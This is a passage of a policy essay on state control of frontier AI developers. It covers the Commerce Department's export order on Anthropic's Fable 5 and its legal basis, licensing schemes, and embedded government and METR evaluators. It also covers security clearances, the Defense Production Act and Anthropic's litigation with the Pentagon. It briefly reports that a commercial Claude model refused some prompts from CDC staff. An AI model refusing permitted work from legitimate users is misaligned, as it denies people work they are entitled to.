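Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to say which of them, if any, the government insisted on. Lutnick's public explanation, reported in Fortune (Bove, 2026), was that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That is a much broader test than whether a user can trick the model into finding software flaws.

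### The legal objections

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, with immediate effect. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says such letters are not new but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

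The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an export might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The most basic objection is that nobody had exported anything. When a user in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer, the model's weights stay on a server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. All three opinions were still on the department's website at the end of June. In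 January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

For foreigners inside the United States, the department had to rely on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that a chatbot's reply releases neither. The department's best answer is that access to a model may be as good as a copy if a rival can extract its abilities through distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to the model and training another model on the replies. But programmers can also recover source code from finished software, slowly and with difficulty, and the regulations still exclude finished software from the deemed-export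 rule, so it would be odd to treat distillation more strictly.

Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that the model's outputs are the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the two models as a whole and never mentioned particular outputs.

The regulation on military intelligence also fit the order poorly, because it concerns particular countries and the order applied to Danes and Japanese as much as to Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that Fable 5's reported abilities gave the department some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground. The House members also asked whether the department had carried out the interagency review and given the public notice that the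 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review and Mayer Brown, writing after its publication, were more sceptical, and the letter's text makes the department's case look weaker. No court has decided the matter. The 2018 act exempts most of the department's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it made a poor decision.

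One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order struck down. The American company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, so the legal question it raised is still open. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

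This may well happen again. An order that lasts 18 days is likely to end before a judge rules on it, and the developer has good reason to negotiate instead of suing, because it will want to release another model within months and the same officials could stop that one too.

### A rule for every developer and an order to one

A rule that covers a whole class of models, such as the EU's compute threshold, binds both Google and Moonshot if they sell in Europe. A developer planning a model can work out its duties without asking an official.

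Lutnick's letter named two models made by one company. Formally it was only a veto, since it restricted whom Anthropic could serve and required nothing else. But Lutnick had given no standard for lifting the veto, so Anthropic had to ask him what would be enough. An official in that position can ask for things that the law does not let him order. Export law does not require developers to set up research teams for the government's priorities or lend it computing capacity, yet Anthropic announced both on the day Lutnick withdrew the order. Anthropic may have offered them freely, but it had a strong incentive to be generous. For two weeks the state's power over Anthropic came close to the level labelled "direct" in the grid, and it extended beyond whom the company could serve.

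Individual orders also make it easier to treat similar companies differently. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow certain military uses, and the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the administration acted out of spite, and Amazon's report is enough to explain the timing. But when an order has no stated criteria, neither the company nor outsiders can tell whether the reason was security or a grudge.

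Anthropic complained that the same standard, applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". If that is right, the government could hardly have adopted the standard as a general rule, because it would have had to stop OpenAI and Google as well. Robert Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice, argued in a 1949 case about advertising on delivery trucks that the best practical protection against arbitrary government was to make officials impose on everyone whatever they wanted to impose on a few. That protection is weaker here than it was for delivery trucks, because only three American companies are at the frontier, but a rule that stopped all three would still have set off a much bigger fight than a letter to one.

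Orders to one company can also influence others. OpenAI is not known to have received a letter about GPT-5.6, but it held the model back on request. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded in June that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. No law required this, but the claim fairly described how the two companies behaved that month. Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that MONITOR would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

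### Whether a vague licence is any better

Many people on both sides of the June dispute wanted Congress to replace such orders with a statute. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties, and he accepted that the government should be able to block a model that failed. But a licensing act that let the Commerce Secretary refuse any model that posed "unacceptable risks" would give the Secretary the same discretion over every frontier developer's future releases that Lutnick had over Fable 5. By this argument, a vague licence is worse than an occasional letter, because every developer would always need the Secretary's goodwill.

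Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented developers from the previous section, submit models with identical scores on a test of hacking ability. The regulator approves Alder's in two weeks but keeps Birch's for four months of "further evaluation". If the act only mentions unacceptable risks, Birch will struggle to show that the regulator did anything wrong. Birch has a strong case if the act instead forbids releasing any model that can break into more than five of fifty test networks without human help, and Birch's model broke into three. The objection is therefore largely correct, but only about vague licences.

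Even a vague licence has one advantage over a letter: it creates a record of decisions that other developers can cite. If the regulator approves Alder's model but treats a similar model from Birch differently, Birch can challenge the difference in court. American courts sometimes overturn agency decisions that treat like cases differently without explanation. In June 2026 Anthropic had no earlier decision on GPT-5.5 to cite, because the department had never made one. But Birch loses this advantage if approvals are secret or if Congress bars court review, as it largely has for export controls.

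Precise criteria also have drawbacks. Developers can train a model to do well on a known test without making it any safer, and a threshold chosen this year may mean little next year, as happened with the 10²⁶ threshold. A model may also be dangerous in a way that nobody listed. Someone then has to decide what to do in a case the statute does not cover. Grossman and Hart wrote about this residual right, and in an emergency an official will probably hold it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, was one of the four members who had questioned Lutnick a month earlier, so he evidently objected more to how Lutnick used the power than to the power itself.

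The government can soon follow an emergency order to one developer with a rule that covers others. Mayer Brown points out that the export regulations already have a temporary category for newly identified technologies, where the Commerce Department could publish the technical characteristics of the models that worry it. An entry normally expires after a year unless the department renews or replaces it. If the department had followed its letter with such an entry, OpenAI and Google could have seen which abilities would bring their models under the same restriction, and Anthropic could have disputed whether Fable 5 had them. The entry would not have settled whether remote access is an export.

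## Inspectors, security rules and secrecy inside the company

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 because researchers at Amazon had found a weakness in it. If the government had had its own staff inside Anthropic, it might have learned of the weakness without Amazon's help. Governments have long stationed officials in banks, nuclear reactors and slaughterhouses. In defence work, governments also decide who may handle secrets and what those people may publish or sell.

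### Who sees, who stops and who decides

An inspector examines the work and reports on it, and someone else decides how to respond. A monitor with halting power can stop the work immediately. In an American slaughterhouse, for example, a federal inspector can stop the line, and the plant may not slaughter without an inspector present. An appointed executive runs the company, as state-chosen managers do in a rescue. An appointed director has one vote among several, like a director whose seat comes with a block of shares.

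In the grid, these people hold the rights to inspect, veto and operate, with the director somewhere in between. If a developer could train a model only with a government monitor in the building, the state could also slow the company down by hiring too few monitors.

### Nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in 1978 and keeps at least two at each site. Its long-standing rules require the owner to give them a free office and the same immediate access as a regular employee, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors watch the control room, follow maintenance work and read the plant's fault records. They are federal employees and answer to a supervisor in one of the commission's regional offices.

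The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down immediately, but its resident inspectors can't. The commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down in March 1987 after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

An inspector may normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The limit is meant to prevent capture, in which inspectors who share a workplace (and often a small town) with the company's staff come to see problems as they do. Rotating inspectors does nothing about leniency higher up. In the autumn of 2001, the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but then let the plant run until February. Workers soon found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that the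 staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money.

Bank examiners have even wider access. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps resident teams at the largest ones. By law, these examiners may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They rate the bank's condition and management and can tell it to fix problems, but only the agency can formally order it to stop a practice or remove an executive. The examiner in charge of a large bank normally changes every five years, and a senior examiner who leaves the agency must wait a year before working for that bank.

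Even so, about 65 of the Comptroller's examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the portfolio out of its routine reports to the agency. The examiners had a right to the figures but didn't know to ask for them. An evaluator at an AI developer could easily miss a training run that the company left out of its reports.

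Rotating inspectors would also be harder in frontier AI. The nuclear commission can move inspectors among more than fifty sites, but only three American developers are at the frontier, so an evaluator leaving Anthropic would probably go next to OpenAI or Google, knowing how Anthropic trains its models. Bank examiners also see rivals' secrets, and they face criminal penalties for disclosing them. Congress could set similar penalties for AI evaluators, which would deter deliberate leaks but wouldn't stop evaluators from unconsciously using what they had learned.

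### Government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would create a similar system for frontier AI. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. According to Jacobs' office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), the bill would introduce civil penalties, create emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and leave states free to adopt stronger protections.

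Under the draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the developer released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The evaluators would act as inspectors, like the resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, but only their political superior, the Commerce Secretary, could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

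Testing before internal use would also cover models that developers use only for their own research. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. In the grid, this would give the state a strong right over what a company trains, which no American law on frontier AI now does.

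Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately. Until then, the government could stop a model but would have no evaluators in place to advise it on which one.

How much the evaluators could do would also depend on how many the government hired. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised this problem about another framework, which would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release but not let it block one. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Resident evaluators should be faster, because they can follow a model through training instead of starting when it is finished. The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment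 could be quicker and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. That favours SAFE over the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, which rely on outside verifiers.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred to let companies appoint their own inspectors. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them independently, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

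The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX then agreed to:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Have an in-house team watching over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
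| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee for a review of compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. The pledges are voluntary, and Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). An auditor who finds that a company's controls don't work tells the company's own board, and the accord gives officials no power to order a repair.

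The accord therefore gives the state no legal right over any of the seven decisions, though it may still give officials some influence. The companies agreed to the dates with a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, less than six months after the same administration had stopped two models by letter. A company that missed a deadline would not break any law, but it would have to explain itself to officials who could make its next release difficult.

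### Private evaluators

Anthropic had already gone further than the accord requires. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In October the company began with six people from METR, a nonprofit. They have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

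Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

The comparison with banks has obvious weaknesses. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges goes too far in calling the arrangement so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR publishes its results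 and outsiders would probably notice if Anthropic dismissed it. Publishing gives METR one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports the bank must keep confidential.

OpenAI's arrangements have changed in the same direction. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, OpenAI (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm its safety claims or add evidence to them. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements that let METR and three other organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

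Money is another difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. An evaluator building a business on that scale has reason to keep its clients happy.

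Industry funding isn't necessarily a problem. The nuclear commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, but a reactor owner can't withhold the fee or choose a friendlier inspector, whereas an AI developer can do both.

None of these private arrangements gives the state any power. Officials can read what METR publishes, as anyone can. Congress could change that fairly easily by requiring developers to admit evaluators and evaluators to send CAISI their unredacted findings. The state would then have a right to be informed about much of what happens inside the company, and arguably a right to inspect it, even if the evaluators remained private employees.

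### Clearances, protected sites and classification

Security rules can affect a company's internal operations more than any of these evaluators can, even when no official works there. The American system has three main instruments.

A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see secret information. In the United States, an employer with secret work has to sponsor the applicant, and investigators look into the applicant's foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Normally only citizens qualify. Holders must keep reporting certain facts about their private lives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he had not disclosed a personal relationship to the government, which Hashim and colleagues call a seeming violation of his clearance.

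Requiring a security clearance for everyone who works with model weights would limit whom a developer could hire. MacroPolo, a research group, estimated that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 were originally from China, slightly more than were from the United States. Many have since become citizens or could, but a developer would still lose some of its staff, as Anthropic nearly did when Lutnick's June order covered its foreign employees. Those refused a clearance could do little about it, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that an outside board could not review the merits of a denial.

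Companies also need clearance to do secret work. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and its most senior manager and security officers must hold personal clearances. The state can therefore veto appointments to those jobs for as long as the company wants secret work. Other directors may go without a clearance if the board formally excludes them from secret material, but they then oversee work they aren't allowed to ask about.

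The most sensitive intelligence work takes place in rooms or buildings that officials have accredited after checking for thick enough walls, controlled entrances and protection against eavesdropping. Staff leave their phones outside. If a developer kept the only copy of a model in such a building, cut off from the public internet, it could no longer sell access to ordinary customers. It could keep a second copy elsewhere to serve them, but a thief would target that copy instead.

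Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. A training method that Anthropic developed with its own money falls outside that definition. If an intelligence agency commissioned a model trained on secret data, the agency could classify the model. The developer could then not publish classified details about it, and could supply it only to cleared customers who needed it for their work.

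Congress has made two exceptions that let the government keep private ideas secret. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose what is in a patent application, even if no public money paid for the work, and several thousand such orders are in force. An AI developer can avoid this by not applying for a patent. The Atomic Energy Act is much harder to avoid because it restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment anyone produces it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A similar law for AI could make it a crime for researchers to give a talk about their own discovery. It is uncertain whether the Constitution allows such a law. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

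Officials can also keep their own rules secret. The White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials treat developers alike.

### Owners who may not run their own company

American rules on foreign-owned defence firms show how far a security requirement can separate ownership from control. A company under foreign ownership, control or influence can't get or keep a facility clearance until it has dealt with the risk that its owner will obtain secrets or disrupt secret work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, chooses among several remedies:

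| Remedy | The foreign owner's position | Who runs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too small a stake to appoint a director | The existing board, which formally bars the owner from secrets |
| Security control agreement | A right to a board seat, but no effective control | The board, with at least one cleared outside director |
| Special security agreement | Effective control | A board on which cleared outside directors outnumber the owner's |
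| Proxy agreement | Effective control | Cleared US citizens who vote the owner's shares |
| Voting trust | Effective control | Cleared US citizens who also hold legal title to the shares |

Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner hands its votes to a small group of proxy holders, usually at least three. They must be US citizens living in the country, with clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its owner, and the agency has to approve them. They sit on the board, appoint the managers and set business policy without taking instructions from the owner. The company also has to control visits and communications with the owner, so the owner may know fairly little about what its subsidiary does.

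The owner is still entitled to the profits. The agreement may also require the owner's consent for a few major steps, such as selling, merging or dissolving the business or filing for bankruptcy. QinetiQ, a British defence company, for years ran much of its American business through a proxy board and included the results in its own accounts. Foreign owners accept these terms because the subsidiary can receive secrets at every classification level, which a special security agreement does not automatically allow.

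Suppose a Norwegian group buys all of Alder, which then seeks top-secret work under a proxy agreement. The group wants Alder to stop training large models and sell cheaper ones instead. The proxy holders may refuse, and the group can't simply vote them out. On Grossman and Hart's definition, the group has lost most of what makes it an owner, because other people decide nearly everything the agreement doesn't mention.

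But the American state has gained only part of what the group lost. The proxy holders are private citizens who must protect the owner's financial interests as well as the nation's secrets, and the Pentagon can't tell them which models to train. The state checks their loyalty and independence but leaves business policy to them, so I think it would be a mistake to classify Alder as government-controlled. Alder might still meet a literal reading of the European statisticians' test, because the state approves a majority of its board.

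The leading American developers have no foreign majority owner, so they don't need proxy agreements. Congress could in principle impose something similar on American owners by requiring cleared trustees to vote the founders' shares in any company whose models passed some level of danger. Shareholders would keep their profits, and the government wouldn't need to buy any shares.

### Whether security mandates are ordinary regulation

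There is a good case that security rules are ordinary regulation. Ports, chemical plants and reactors have to meet security standards, and they are not usually called state-controlled for that reason. A frontier developer also wants to protect its weights from theft, so a security mandate mostly requires it to do more of what it would do anyway.

Without regulation, a developer would probably spend too little on security, because it bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose better security would reduce the chance of theft by ten percentage points, and a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and the rest of the country $50 billion. The developer would pay up to $500 million for the improvement, although it is worth $5.5 billion to the country as a whole. Governments regulate pollution for much the same reason. They also know more than any company about how foreign intelligence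 services work, so they may be better able to set the standard.

The case against is that a port can carry on its business while guards check people at the gate, but a frontier developer's business consists largely of what its researchers know. By deciding who may have that knowledge, a state can break up a research team, withhold information from directors and end a collaboration without giving any order about a model. The state can also misjudge people. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communist ties. The US government held him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles.

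How much control a security rule gives the state depends largely on who applies it. A rule that no employee acting alone may copy the model weights, and that the company must log every access, is ordinary regulation, because the developer still chooses its employees and an inspector can check the log. If officials must approve each employee and courts won't review their reasons, the state has a veto over staffing that few regulators in other industries have. American companies can currently avoid most of this control by turning down classified work. If the requirement were instead tied to a model's size or capability, a frontier developer could avoid it only by no longer making frontier models.

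If the government classified Anthropic's weights and test results, private evaluators such as METR would need staff with security clearances to examine them, and could publish their findings only after officials had removed anything secret.

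## Government contracts and compelled orders

A developer can avoid many security rules by turning down classified work, but only if it can afford to lose the government as a customer. A state that buys enough from a company can get it to accept terms that no law imposes. American law also lets the government compel some sales for national defence. At a meeting in February 2026, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both exclusion and compulsion.

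### How a customer comes to control a supplier

A customer gains power over a supplier as losing that customer becomes more expensive. At first the customer may account for a large share of revenue. The supplier then adapts its product to the customer's specification, for example by training a model for secret military networks, and nobody else will pay for the adaptation. If the contract also forbids sales to others, the supplier can't arrange a replacement customer in advance. The customer can then ask for things that aren't in the contract, because refusing would cost the supplier more than agreeing.

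Lockheed Martin built the F-22 fighter to the US Air Force's requirements, and in 1997 Congress barred its export. When the Pentagon decided in 2009 to buy no more, Lockheed couldn't sell the aircraft to Japan, which had shown interest, and production ended about two years later. A customer this dominant can also push its suppliers into merging, as the Pentagon did with arms makers in the 1990s.

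Two hypothetical developers, Cedar and Dogwood, each take in $10 billion a year and have $9 billion of costs that they can't cut within the year, mostly computing contracts and salaries. The state provides 3 percent of Cedar's revenue ($300 million) and 60 percent of Dogwood's ($6 billion). If the state stops buying, Cedar's profit falls from $1 billion to $700 million, while Dogwood's $1 billion profit becomes a $5 billion loss.

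Suppose the state tells both companies to drop a restriction on military use, a change that would drive away private customers worth $500 million a year. Cedar refuses because agreeing would cost it more than the state's business is worth, while Dogwood agrees because refusing would cost it $6 billion. The state could probably also get Dogwood to change what it trains or who runs the company.

Revenue share is only a rough guide. If private customers were waiting for computing capacity, Dogwood might replace $5.7 billion of the lost revenue within the year. It would then lose only $300 million, the same as Cedar, and could also refuse. A general-purpose model on rented chips is much easier to sell to other customers than a fighter aircraft, unless the developer trained it on the state's secret data.

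### What an exclusive contract takes away

In an exclusive contract, a supplier promises a buyer not to sell a product or service to anyone else. The promise may cover one model, such as a version trained for an intelligence agency, or everything the company makes. If it covers everything and the buyer is a government, the government decides whom the company may serve. It is also the company's dominant customer, which statisticians treat as an indicator of state control.

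Other clauses can restrict a company even if it keeps its other customers. Pentagon contracts commonly forbid suppliers from releasing information about the work without an official's approval. Such a clause could prevent an AI developer from sharing safety test results with outside researchers.

A contract can also remove the developer's right to refuse uses. If it permits "all lawful uses" instead of listing particular ones, the residual control right over the model's use passes from the developer to the state. For a general-purpose model, losing that right may well matter more than losing other customers.

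### Compelled orders under the Defense Production Act

A government contract normally needs the company's consent. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can place an order without that consent if the order serves national defence and carries a priority rating. A company that can fill a rated order generally has to accept it and deliver it ahead of unrated work. The company must also pass the rating on to its suppliers, so a cloud provider might have to put the order first too. If a rated order took a third of Cedar's computing capacity, Cedar would have to cut back its private services or delay training its next model.

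The government pays for what it orders, and the company can charge up to what it would charge for a comparable unrated order. The act protects the company from claims for damages if a rated order makes it late for another customer. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Lawyers disagree about whether such an order could override a developer's terms of use. The act lets the president require "acceptance and performance" of contracts, and the government could argue that it would only be ordering a model the developer already supplies. But the act's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment. A developer could argue that its limits on use are among those terms. The government could reply that "terms of sale or payment" covers matters such as price and delivery, not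 what a buyer does with the goods.

An order to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain requests would be harder to defend. The regulations also let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a retrained model is arguably a new product. The developer could also argue that the order violates the First Amendment by forcing it to express something it disagrees with.

Anthropic's terms of use were separate from its model's behaviour. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. In 2025, however, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An order that struck out Anthropic's terms would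 have left such refusals in place.

Congress gives most of the Defense Production Act an expiry date and has repeatedly extended it. The government was still using the act in October 2026, when the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced plans to provide up to $150 million for oil refineries. The power to issue priority orders was probably also in force then, because it shares an expiry clause with the power to fund industry.

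In June, Trump had found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. That wording comes from a part of the act about voluntary agreements between companies, which doesn't compel anyone to sell. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have kept widening the meaning of national defence. A president who read the term that broadly would have little trouble bringing frontier AI under the act.

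### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. The dispute was narrow, since Anthropic's terms already allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations.

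On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

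At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He did not carry out the threat to use the act.

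Anthropic received two formal letters on 4 March, each designating it a risk under a different law. The same morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

#### Two lawsuits

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation and both public orders on 26 March. Lin (2026) noted that the Pentagon could still switch to other AI suppliers. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, and considered the financial risk to one company "relatively contained".

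In her full ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had punished it without giving it a chance to respond. The first designation relied on a law about the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth announced it. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but Anthropic has no access to models once the Pentagon has installed them. The government stopped disputing this and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it.

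On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which relied on a broader 2018 law covering manipulation by "any person". *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI disputes, describes the reasoning. The majority held that a company's motive doesn't matter under this law. It reasoned that the lack of a remote off switch didn't remove the risk, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains one. The majority also decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

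Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because it lists manipulation alongside sabotage. That reading would exclude a supplier that openly states its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

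The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different measures.

| Measure | What it cut off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the Pentagon's contracts | The Pentagon's own purchases | Neither court questioned its right to choose suppliers |
| Second designation | Claude in Pentagon information systems, including through contractors | Upheld in September |
| First designation | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Struck down in August |
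| Hegseth's public order | All business between Anthropic and military contractors | Struck down in August |
| Trump's public order | Use by every federal agency | Ruled unlawful retaliation in August |

They disagree about why the government acted. Lin relied partly on the timing, since the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal, and partly on the wording of the orders, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology. The D.C. majority pointed to the contract term Anthropic had refused. Both motives were probably present, but the term alone doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

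On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands until the court acts.

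### Who should decide on lawful uses

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders, Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto. If existing law permits too much surveillance, Congress can change it. Commanders also need to know in advance that a system will be available. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

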